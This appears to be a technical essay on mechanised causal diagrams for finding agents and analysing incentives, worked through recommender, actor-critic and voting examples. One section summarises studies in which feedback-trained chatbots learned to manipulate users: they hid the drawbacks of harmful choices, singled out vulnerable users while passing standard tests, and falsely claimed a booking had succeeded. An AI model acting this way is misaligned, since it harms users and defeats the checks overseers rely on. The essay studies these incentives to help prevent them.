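The scores are relevant to the assumption that agents respond optimally to every change in how their actions affect the world. They are not evidence for or against any particular mechanism arrow, because none of the main tasks makes such a change and then checks whether the model's policy changes in response. A model that stops measuring too early may miss a change in its surroundings that more measurements would have revealed, and an experimenter would then miss an arrow. The scores also vary by degree, whereas the labelling procedure gives the same label to a system that adapts in one odd circumstance and one that adapts to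 everything.

Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Earlier training may have rewarded a model for short answers or quick completion, so one that seems to slack may be pursuing another goal. Their method also works only on tasks that divide neatly into parts, and they assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. They ran all the tests in one simulated environment in March and April 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since.

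Two papers from September 2026 come closer to testing mechanisms. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) examines whether the internal activity of a language model with frozen weights contains information about the mechanism behind what it observes. The experiment trained decoders, small programs that read this activity, on 504 cases from twelve families of artificial environments and tested them on 360 cases from six other families. Actions and states were randomly relabelled so that the decoders couldn't recognise a mechanism by a familiar name. A linear decoder found substantial information about the mechanism in the model's last layer. A model's internal state can therefore reflect how its current environment works even when its weights are fixed. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information to make choices.

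*EVOKE* (2026) addresses this with a training method that takes a situation a language model has encountered and replaces the goal, while keeping the state, the history and the available actions the same. In a mechanised graph, this corresponds to changing Ũ and leaving the rest of the environment as it was. A model that has seen each situation with only one goal can succeed by linking familiar situations to habitual actions. If two goals call for different actions in the same situation, the model has to take the goal into account to succeed at both. The same pairs of goals could serve as a test, since a policy that ignores Ũ would choose the same action under both.

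### Mechanisms that nobody can set

An experimenter can edit a prompt in seconds, but many mechanisms are much harder to change. Critics of the framework argue that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and the only evidence about it comes from the variable it governs, it is the modeller's construct and could take almost any form. They would also reverse the arrow so that it runs from X to X̃, because the mouse learns how slippery the ice is by sliding on it, and so its idea of the ice depends on where it has ended up.

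The second complaint confuses the odds with what the program has learned about them. The two-round graph of the bandit represents these separately. The odds are one node, with an arrow to the reward. What the program has learned about the odds is part of its rule for the second round, and arrows run into that rule from the first arm and the first reward. This graph therefore already contains the arrow from experience to belief that the critics want, but marginalising the first round hides it.

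The first complaint is more serious. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and set every variable, including every mechanism, because its causal relationships are otherwise ill-defined. Ice and neural networks meet this requirement because people can salt ice and retrain networks. It is much less clear how anyone would set the way a person's opinions respond to what they read without changing anything else about the person. An arrow from such a mechanism is in effect a prediction about an experiment that nobody has specified, so by the framework's own rule it should be left out of the graph until somebody specifies the experiment.

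Noise can produce spurious arrows even when experimenters can set every variable. The mouse's box has thirty ordered pairs of variables, and twenty-three of them have no arrow. With one comparison for each pair and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an experimenter should expect about one spurious arrow. The procedure makes many comparisons for each pair, so the expected number would be higher. A system with a hundred object-level variables, each with its own mechanism variable, has 39,800 ordered pairs.

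Choosing the variables may be harder still. Suppose a researcher has a record of the colour of every cell in a simulated world at every moment. A mouse in that world moves from cell to cell, so no single variable in the record represents the mouse or its choice. The discovery procedure starts from variables like "the mouse goes left", so someone has to find these first.

Defenders of the framework reply that its main value is conceptual. They argue that the experiments, as long as they are possible in principle, give a definite meaning to the claim that something is an agent or that a diagram has the right arrows. They don't expect to run a program that lists all the agents in an environment. Two people who disagree about the thermostat, for example, may find that they expect the same result from every experiment, and that only one of them was including the designers.

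That answers the worries about noise and scale well. It is less helpful for mechanisms that nobody knows how to set, since even a thought experiment needs a definite intervention. It is also a partial concession, because Kenton and colleagues present their procedure as a way to discover agents from empirical data. But they also recommend it for thought experiments that check whether a diagram is correct, and for this a modeller needs only a clear account of what would change and which parts of the system would have a chance to adapt.

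## A recommender that predicts clicks: one diagram, two verdicts

Kenton and colleagues used a thought experiment of this kind to check a diagram from *Agent Incentives*. The diagram represents a system that recommends posts to a website's users. Everitt and his co-authors had used it to argue that one design would give the system no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that the diagram fits two different systems, and that the argument is convincing for only one of them.

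### A reward for predicted clicks

The obvious way to train a recommender is to reward it for clicks. Clicks depend partly on a user's opinions, which posts can change. Several researchers have suggested that a recommender could therefore get more clicks by nudging users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* raises a similar worry about posts that provoke strong emotions.

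The object-level diagram has five variables:

- $H_1$, the user's original opinions;
- M, the system's model of those opinions;
- D, the posts that the system chooses;
- $H_2$, the user's opinions after seeing the posts;
- U, the number of clicks.

The system observes M before it chooses. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions, along the path D → $H_2$ → U. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on $H_2$.

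Everitt and his co-authors propose changing only the reward. Instead of the number of actual clicks, it would be the number that a separate model predicts the chosen posts would get from a user with the original opinions. In the new diagram, U is the number of predicted clicks, and its inputs are D and M. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, $H_2$, but no arrow leaves $H_2$. Since $H_2$ is no longer on a path to the utility, the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on it. The system has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it would still recommend posts that suit the user.

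The proposal requires that the prediction concern the original user and exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests doing this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the website offered it individually. But the diagram is the same whether or not the designers train the model this way.

### Where the predictor comes from

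Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism for each variable. $\tilde H_2$ is the way users' opinions respond to posts, Ũ is the way predicted clicks depend on the posts and on M, and D̃ is the recommendation policy. A terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃ because training rewards the policy for predicted clicks. Whether an arrow also runs from $\tilde H_2$ to Ũ is an open question.

That depends on how the engineers built the predictor. In practice they usually fit it to records of what past users clicked on. If posts had changed those users' opinions in a different way, the users would have clicked on different things, and the engineers would have ended up with a different predictor. The policy would then have learned to recommend different posts. The graph therefore contains the path

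$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$$

If the engineers instead meet the condition in *Agent Incentives*, the predictor doesn't depend on how opinions respond to posts, and there is no arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to Ũ. Both systems have the same object-level variables and the same arrows between them, so nobody could tell from the original diagram which system it represents.

An invented example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the system chooses between a mild feed and an extreme feed for each user, and the score is the share of posts that the user clicks on. Users click on 60 per cent of mild posts, whatever their opinions. The extreme feed shifts a user's opinions with probability s, and any shift happens at the start. Users who have shifted click on 80 per cent of extreme posts, and the others click on 50 per cent. On average, past users therefore clicked on this share of the extreme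 feed:

$$0.5(1 - s) + 0.8s = 0.50 + 0.3s$$

A predictor fit to these records gives the extreme feed a score of 0.50 + 0.3s. A predictor for the original user gives it 0.50, because that user's opinions haven't shifted.

| Predictor | Mild feed | Extreme feed, s = 0.2 | Extreme feed, s = 0.6 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past users | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 | mild at s = 0.2, extreme at s = 0.6 |
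| For the original user | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | mild at both |

With the fitted predictor, the system switches to the extreme feed once s is above one third. With the other predictor, it never switches.

The verdict in *Agent Incentives* is still correct by its own definition. Take the fitted predictor with s = 0.6, so that the system recommends the extreme feed for a score of 0.68. Now suppose that this user's opinions stay as they would have been under the mild feed. The score remains 0.68, because the calculation doesn't use the user's later opinions. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on $H_2$. (If the system earned actual clicks, its expected score would drop from 0.68 to 0.50.)

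But that test changes one user's opinions in one run. If users in general became harder to shift and the engineers refitted the predictor, the system would go back to the mild feed. At every value of s, it recommends the same feed as a system that is rewarded for actual clicks, so the redesign has removed the incentive from the diagram without changing any recommendations.

Fitting the predictor once and freezing it doesn't help much. Suppose the engineers fit it when s is 0.6, and s later falls to 0.2. The system will keep recommending the extreme feed, because the predictor still reflects how easily users shifted when it was fitted. Testing only the frozen system will show no response to s. The arrow reappears if the test includes the fitting, as in Kenton and colleagues' repeated-rounds interpretation, where a mechanism intervention also applies to past rounds.

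### Does the system try to change opinions?

Kenton and colleagues interpret the path from $\tilde H_2$ to D̃ as a sign that the system influences users in a goal-directed way, since its policy adapts to how its recommendations affect them. I think this is right for the invented example, where the system switches to the extreme feed only when that feed is good at shifting users. But the path alone can't establish that the influence is goal-directed.

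In the job-market game, the share of hard workers affected the worker's rule through the employer's rule, but the worker had no influence over that share, so nobody would say she was trying to change it. The recommender does influence opinions, so there is a stronger case that it is trying to change them. But a policy can also respond to $\tilde H_2$ because it is avoiding influence. Suppose the engineers subtract a penalty from the score of any feed that tends to shift users. The policy would then move away from the extreme feed as s rises, but the graph would contain the same path. An analyst has to look at which way the policy changes to tell the two cases apart.

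### When the object-level diagram is enough

Kenton and colleagues say that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, and they list published work that relies on it, including studies of unfair predictions and of agents that tamper with their own rewards. If one graph can represent two systems that warrant different conclusions, the graph alone can't determine which conclusion is correct. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the analysis is reliable only when no mechanism of a non-decision variable has incoming arrows. The recommender with the fitted predictor breaks this condition, because U is not a decision and Ũ has an arrow from $\tilde H_2$.

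They don't prove the condition as a theorem, but it mirrors an extra assumption they need to recover a mechanised graph from its game graph, which doesn't show arrows into non-decision mechanisms.

The arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to Ũ is not terminal because it fails the second check. U has no effects to cut, so Ũ still responds to $\tilde H_2$ when the experimenter runs that check. The labelling procedure therefore works on this system. It labels D a decision, U a utility and $H_2$ a chance variable, and returns the same diagram as *Agent Incentives*. The problem comes from using this correct diagram to answer a question about mechanisms.

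The condition is a weaker version of the principle of independent mechanisms, which rules out all arrows between mechanisms. The fourth assumption of the labelling theorem is weaker still:

| Assumption | Mouse on ice | Recommender, predictor for the original user | Recommender, predictor fitted to past users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows between mechanisms | fails | fails | fails |
| Arrows only into decision rules | holds | holds | fails |
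| Terminal edges only into decision rules | holds | holds | holds |

The assumption that mechanisms are independent has been useful in the physical sciences. Kenton and colleagues note that it contributed to the discovery of the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere. But they expect it to fail for the data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. They hope their discovery procedure can find the arrows that violate the assumption, so that researchers can still use methods based on independence where it holds.

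After the mouse example, we could still keep most of the principle by making an exception for decision rules and assuming independence everywhere else. The fitted predictor rules this out, since neither $\tilde H_2$ nor Ũ is a decision rule. The same problem arises whenever people fit part of a system to data. For example, a bank's credit score formula changes if the bank updates it after borrowers start to repay differently. Kenton and colleagues say that their condition is often reasonable to assume, because researchers often assume that all mechanisms are independent. This gives little support for assuming it in systems with learned components, where there is a specific reason to expect arrows between mechanisms.

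In other respects, the condition is stricter than necessary. If brine from the mouse's patch of ice makes another animal's patch more slippery, there is an arrow into a non-decision mechanism. But the other patch doesn't affect the cheese, and the incentives in the mouse's diagram don't change. An arrow of this kind matters only if it lies on a path from the mechanism of the variable in question to the agent's decision rule.

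Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised models could support a more general incentive analysis that allows for dependent mechanisms, but they leave this to future work. The mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues don't provide that analysis, because they allow arrows only into decision rules and so meet the condition by construction. The 2024 extension by Mishra and colleagues instead addresses which agents know about which changes.

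### Drawing the past users

A defender of one-layer diagrams could reply that the original diagram left out the past data. They could then add the posts that past users saw (D′), those users' opinions afterwards ($H_2'$), their clicks (C′), and the predictor that the engineers fitted to those clicks (F). The new arrows include $H_2'$ → C′ → F, and F has arrows into both U and D if the system can consult the predictor before it chooses.

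This removes the arrow into Ũ, because the mechanism of U is now just the instruction to look up the chosen posts in F, and that instruction stays the same however users behave. The graph also now has a directed path from $H_2'$ through C′ and F to D, so it admits a response incentive to past users' opinions under the response incentive criterion. An analyst can now see from the object-level diagram that past influence on users may shape today's recommendations.

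The verdict on today's users doesn't change, however, because there is still no path from $H_2$ to U. The system has no instrumental control incentive on $H_2$, even though it will choose the extreme feed if past users were easy to shift. The enlarged diagram helps only if the analyst also asks what the system responds to, and works out that past and present users react to posts in the same way.

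The last step creates another problem, because $\tilde H_2'$ and $\tilde H_2$ describe the same fact about people. Leaving them unconnected implies that the susceptibility of past users is irrelevant to that of present users. But an arrow from one to the other would lead into a non-decision mechanism, which breaks the reliability condition again. The modeller can avoid both problems by making s an object-level variable with arrows into $H_2'$ and $H_2$. The graph then admits a response incentive to s, and the reliability condition holds. There is still no control incentive on $H_2$, so checking only for control incentives can miss something of interest even when the condition is met.

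The two-layer graph is a summary of the longer history shown in the other graph. If the modeller treats the predictor as part of Ũ, drops the past users and merges the two copies of each mechanism, as in the bandit example, the route from $\tilde H_2'$ through past opinions and past clicks becomes the single arrow $\tilde H_2$ → Ũ.

Adding future users to the diagram makes a bigger difference. Many websites regularly refit their predictors on new clicks. Suppose training rewards the system for its total predicted clicks over two rounds. The posts in the first round affect opinions, opinions affect actual clicks, those clicks affect the next predictor, and the next predictor affects the reward in the second round. This is a directed path from D through $H_2$ to a utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions after all. (The criterion covers a single decision, but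 analysts can apply it here by fixing the system's policy for the second round.) If training counts only the current round, the path no longer reaches a utility, and the incentive disappears.

### Leaving opinions out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the predicted-clicks proposal as a special case of a more general method. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since there may be no acceptable way to rank them. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. Their method gives the agent no credit for anything it achieves through its effect on the beliefs or the price, instead of rewarding it for producing the right ones.

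The designer first picks a default action, ā. The agent's objective for any other action a is then

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

The objective is the return that would follow if the agent took action a now and followed policy π later, while the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under the default action. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same nested construction, but to analyse an agent rather than train one. No path leads from the agent's action through Z to this objective, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

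Suppose the default in the invented example is the mild feed. Users' opinions then count as unshifted whichever feed the system recommends, so the extreme feed scores 0.50 and the mild feed scores 0.60. The system therefore recommends the mild feed at every value of s.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way, so it adapts to changes in the delicate state but doesn't cause them for its own benefit.

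Designers can estimate the default values by simulating what would happen under some trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or holding that state at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues classify the proposal in *Agent Incentives* as holding the state fixed, because it freezes a model of the user's preferences. Whichever method designers use, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

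The choice of default can bring back the path from $\tilde H_2$ to D̃ even when there is no control incentive. If the default is a feed picked at random, half of users would see the extreme feed, and a share s/2 of all users would shift. The extreme feed then scores 0.50 + 0.15s, so the system recommends it if s is above two thirds. The system responds to how easily opinions shift, but it isn't rewarded for shifting them, because its recommendations are scored against the opinions users would have under the default.

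Designers who use the method also need a causal graph with suitable variables, a way to observe the delicate state, and a moral judgement about what should count as delicate. They must also estimate the objective, and for effects over more than one step, no experiment can do this without further assumptions. Suppose a feed changes how active a user is, and activity affects both later clicks and later opinions. Scoring the feed requires giving activity its actual value where it affects clicks, but its default value where it affects opinions. No real user can be active and inactive at once, but a simulation can compute both, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approximations may be possible elsewhere.

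Ordinary click records raise a similar problem. The score of 0.50 describes users who have seen the extreme feed without shifting. Engineers who can't tell these users from the rest will estimate 0.50 + 0.3s instead, and the system will behave exactly as it did with the fitted predictor. The path-specific objective defines what the predictor should compute, but engineers still need data that let them estimate it.

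Even a perfect estimate removes only the agent's incentive to change opinions, and the agent may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions taken without an incentive to influence it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated recommender from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations become more active. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

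The drift continued, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because any exposure to a topic increased interest in it. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. A rival method, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, looked better at first because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift.

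### Evidence from systems trained on feedback

Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings raise the same concern as recommenders that learn from clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

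One of their four settings contains a path through the user like the one from D through $H_2$ to U. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then either does it or doesn't. Users who go ahead have a good experience at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. The result is good evidence that training can find a rewarding route through the user when one exists, but little evidence of how often real users provide one.

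In a second setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as addiction. When only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Checking only the average effect on a website's users could miss this kind of influence.

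Adding safety examples did little to correct the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking tool failed, filtering stopped it from lying that the booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter blocked only one route to a good rating, whereas a path-specific objective would try to remove the credit for every route through the user's choice.

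None of these users were real. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies that found harmful incentives for recommender systems to influence people. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated them.

Research on real people's preferences suggests a weaker pull, at least towards flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. They measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The differences in the three datasets were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. For false or unjustified moral claims,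 it ranged across the datasets from 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply to 2.3 points against.

These preferences affect a trained system in the same way as past clicks do. Developers often fit a reward to human choices, so people's reactions to agreement can shape the reward and, through it, the policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the step from reward to policy by changing the reward and retraining. They had an automated judge score a small model's replies by rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. They had selected values that were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it.

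Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any retraining, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. This effect is a response to an observation, so it belongs at the object level.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured only the replies, so their results don't show whether agreeing with people changes their minds. To test the path from $\tilde H_2$ to D̃ directly, an experimenter could make users' opinions easier or harder to shift, fit a new predictor to the resulting clicks, and check whether the recommendations change. The simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used would be convenient for this test because the experimenter can change a single number to set how quickly articles change users' preferences.

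## An actor and a critic: how a diagram can miss an agent

In the recommender, engineers fitted a predictor, and a separate policy learned to score well on it. Actor-critic learning, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, combines a predictor and a policy in one learning program. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues use the simplest version, with one action per run, to show how a plausible diagram can leave out an agent.

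### One program, two scores

Suppose a program of this kind steers a simulated mouse in the icy box, with the original p = 0.75 for the ice and q = 0.9 for the cheese. Let A be the move, S the state (the square where the mouse ends up) and R the reward, which is 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise. The critic's output, Q, is a list of ratings, one for each move. Accurate ratings are 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left.

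The actor's utility is Y and the critic's is W:

$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the move it picks, whether or not the mouse then finds cheese. The critic's utility is the negative of the squared difference between that rating and the reward, so on average it does best by rating each move at its true chance of finding cheese. Finding cheese does not itself raise the critic's utility. If the mouse never found any, the critic would get the highest possible utility by rating every move 0.

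At the object level, the move affects the square and the square affects the reward, which gives A → S → R. Y depends on A and Q, and W depends on Y and R. There is no arrow from Q to A, because the actor doesn't look up the ratings during a run. It has learned from earlier runs which move the critic favours, and that knowledge is part of its decision rule. (The arrow from Y to W leaves a utility node. The single-agent diagrams didn't allow this, but Kenton and colleagues' game graphs do.)

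### Christiano's objection

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether incentive analysis is reliable, in a private exchange that Kenton and colleagues report. His example was an actor-critic system. Since the actor only follows the critic's advice, a modeller could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor's action, A, as a chance variable.

In that diagram, the only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is Q → Y → W. Neither the square S nor the reward R is on this path, so by the criterion in *Agent Incentives* the critic has no instrumental control incentive on either. The program steers the mouse towards the cheese, and if the ice reversed, it would learn to steer the other way. But an analyst using this diagram would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence where the mouse goes or whether it gets cheese.

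Kenton and colleagues agree that the conclusion is wrong. They attribute the error to the diagram, which labels the actor's move as a chance variable when it is a decision.

### Which rule responds to what

The mechanism layer shows why the label is wrong. Suppose the ice reverses in every run, so that p = 0.25. An accurate critic now rates left at 0.70 and right at 0.30, and the actor switches to left. But if an experimenter reverses the ice and holds the critic's ratings at their old values, the actor keeps going right. The ice therefore affects the actor's rule only through the critic's, along the path

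$$\tilde S \to \tilde Q \to \tilde A$$

Applying s-reachability to the whole graph gives these direct responses:

| Mechanism | Critic's rule Q̃ responds directly? | Actor's rule Ã responds directly? |
|---|---|---|
| S̃ (the ice) | Yes | No |
| R̃ (placing of the cheese) | Yes | No |
| Q̃ (critic's rule) | – | Yes |
| Ã (actor's rule) | Yes | – |
| Ỹ (how the actor earns its utility) | Yes | Yes, terminal |
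| W̃ (how the critic earns its utility) | Yes, terminal | No |

The critic's rule responds to the actor's rule because the critic is scored only on its rating of the move the actor picks. The critic's rule also responds to the ice, but this response is not terminal, because the ice affects the critic's score only through the reward.

The labelling procedure therefore finds two decisions, A with utility Y and Q with utility W. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the procedure assigns them to separate agents, as in Kenton and colleagues' original description.

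Christiano's diagram also violates the condition from the recommender example that only decision rules have incoming mechanism arrows. It labels A a chance variable, but A's mechanism variable Ã has arrows from Q̃ and Ỹ. An analyst who checked the condition would have known not to trust the diagram.

### The missing incentive concept

Correcting the label doesn't settle whether the system has an incentive to influence the mouse's square. The two-agent diagram meets the condition on mechanism arrows, but the criterion for instrumental control incentives applies only to diagrams with a single agent.

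Applying it to each agent separately gives the wrong answer again. Suppose the actor goes right, but the mouse ends up where going left would have taken it. The actor still earns 0.70, because Y is the critic's rating of going right and doesn't depend on the mouse's actual position. The critic has no control incentive on the square either, since no directed path runs from Q to S.

The difficulty is that the actor can move the mouse but gets its score from the ratings. The critic's score depends on the cheese, but its ratings can't affect the mouse within a run. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the field needs an incentive concept for several agents, and that a useful one must capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic on S and R.

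Researchers had known about this gap for some time. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) covered single actions and announced a second part on several actions and agents. Four years later, Hammond and colleagues still described the extension to several agents as an important next step. They suggested asking whether a game has any rational outcome in which a particular agent has a given incentive. That would deal with multiple equilibria, but it still considers one agent at a time. If the single-agent definition carried over unchanged, the answer would be no for both the actor and the critic.

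### Treating the two as one agent

Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out Q, Y and W. This leaves A → S → R, with A as the decision and R as the utility, which has the same form as the original mouse's diagram. In this version, if the program goes right but the mouse ends up where going left would have put it, the expected reward falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so there is a control incentive on the square, as Christiano's intuition requires.

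A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary also preferred a single agent, and placed the critic inside A's mechanism. But neither the paper nor the summary explains why leaving out the critic is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides an argument by defining when a coarse model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

The modeller first decides which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for. A detailed variable can belong to one coarse variable or to none. The modeller then specifies two translations. One, τ, turns values of the detailed variables into values of the coarse variables. The other, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse mechanisms.

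The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same result:

1. Make a change in the detailed model, let the decision rules adapt, and translate the outcome.
2. Translate the change, make it in the coarse model, and let the decision rules adapt there.

In symbols, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{Sol}(\tilde{\mathcal M};\,\tilde y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{Sol}(\tilde{\mathcal M}^{*};\,\omega(\tilde y))}\big(V^{*}\big)$$

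where ỹ is the change, V and V* are the detailed and coarse object-level variables, and Sol stands for the solutions of each set of mechanism equations after the change. The two sides must agree for every change that ω can translate, and also when nothing changes. If there are several equilibria, each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must be identical. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms also corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

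For the actor-critic system, the translations leave A, S and R as they are. Let $s_a$ be the probability that move a takes the mouse to the right-hand square, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the chances of cheese on the right and on the left. An accurate critic gives each move the rating

$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0$$

and the actor picks the move with the higher rating. But the right-hand side is also the expected reward from move a. A single agent that maximised reward directly would compare the same two numbers and pick the same move, whatever someone did to the ice or the cheese. Jørgensen and colleagues prove on this basis that the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its agent gives a best response with the reward as its utility.

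Christiano's diagram would fail this test. It treats A as a chance variable that doesn't adapt, which implies that after the ice reverses, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time. The actual program goes left and gets it 70 per cent of the time.

The one-agent model is reliable only for changes it can represent. If someone tampers with the critic and swaps its ratings, the mouse goes left even though the ice and the cheese haven't changed. The one-agent model can't predict this because it has no mechanism for the critic. An engineer who wants to know how the program might fail needs the detailed model.

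The proof also assumes that the critic rates both moves accurately, including one that the actor never makes. Best response alone doesn't guarantee this. While the actor always goes right, the critic's rating of left doesn't affect the critic's score, so the critic might rate left at 0. If the ice then reverses, the critic lowers its rating of right to 0.30, and the actor keeps choosing right because 0.30 is more than 0. Neither can do better given the other's rule, but the program gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time when it could get it 70 per cent.

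Jørgensen and colleagues' equations exclude this outcome because their critic's ratings depend only on the ice and the cheese. This restriction also removes the arrow from the actor's rule to the critic's, which breaks the loop between the two rules. Trembling-hand perfection would exclude the outcome too, since an actor that occasionally went left by mistake would give the critic a reason to rate left accurately. Real programs often try unpromising actions on purpose for a similar reason.

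Finally, the result concerns rules that have stopped changing. During training, the actor and the critic both learn, and each affects what the other learns from. Programs that learn together can cycle through strategies without ever settling. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't cover this learning process.

### When a group cannot be an agent

Beyond actor-critic programs, Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. They take a behavioural view, in which a group is an agent to the extent that treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its joint behaviour. The members don't need a leader, a shared plan or even the same aims.

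Under their formal definition, a mechanism belongs to an agent if it responds rationally, for some utility function, to every setting of the other mechanisms. This alone would make everything an agent, because any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes have equal utility. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given its observations, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A rock in a pipe is a trivial agent, and calling it an agent leads to neither false nor useful predictions.

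They then give a condition that rules out agency in the coarse model. A coarse variable is not a non-trivial agent if the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and

- none of the detailed mechanisms that the variable stands for responds to any other mechanism, and
- the translation never gives the same coarse value to different detailed values of the variable's inputs.

If none of the parts can adapt, the whole can't either, as long as the coarse model distinguishes the conditions the parts respond to. Suppose the model instead records both rain and snow as "wet weather", and an automatic awning opens in rain and closes in snow. If the climate shifts from rain to snow, the awning will seem to have changed its policy for wet weather, even though its rule has stayed the same.

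In an online comment, Kenton had written that he expected coarse-graining to preserve the presence of agency but not the number of agents, though he had no results to support this. In the actor-critic case, the number does change, from two agents to one. The theorem supports part of the claim about presence: under its conditions, coarse-graining can't introduce agency where there was none. It doesn't show that agency in the detailed model always survives in the coarse one.

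Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help check systems such as AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded, acting as one agent with another goal. But the theorem only covers groups whose members don't adapt at all, so it doesn't apply to debaters that adapt to each other. Jørgensen and colleagues call the theorem a first example and leave a fuller theory for later work.

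### Countries that vote on pollution

A coarse model may also be useful when it fits only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues test this on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country uses a voting rule to decide how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from the total. The experimenters change individual preferences by lowering $a_{ci}$, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

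In the detailed model, every citizen is a player and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all 1,000. In the coarse model, only the five countries are players. Each country's utility has the same form as its citizens' utilities, with its own coefficients $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. If the coarse model works, an analyst can predict the effect of a tax without calculating an equilibrium among all the citizens.

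The translation ω has to turn changes in 1,000 people's preferences into changes in the preferences of five countries. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. They compared three voting rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.** Citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honesty the best choice. The country then picks the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility.
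- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median vote.
- **Random dictator.** A citizen picked at random decides for the whole country.

The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the changes or, for the random dictator, their average. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Country-as-agent model | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
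| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

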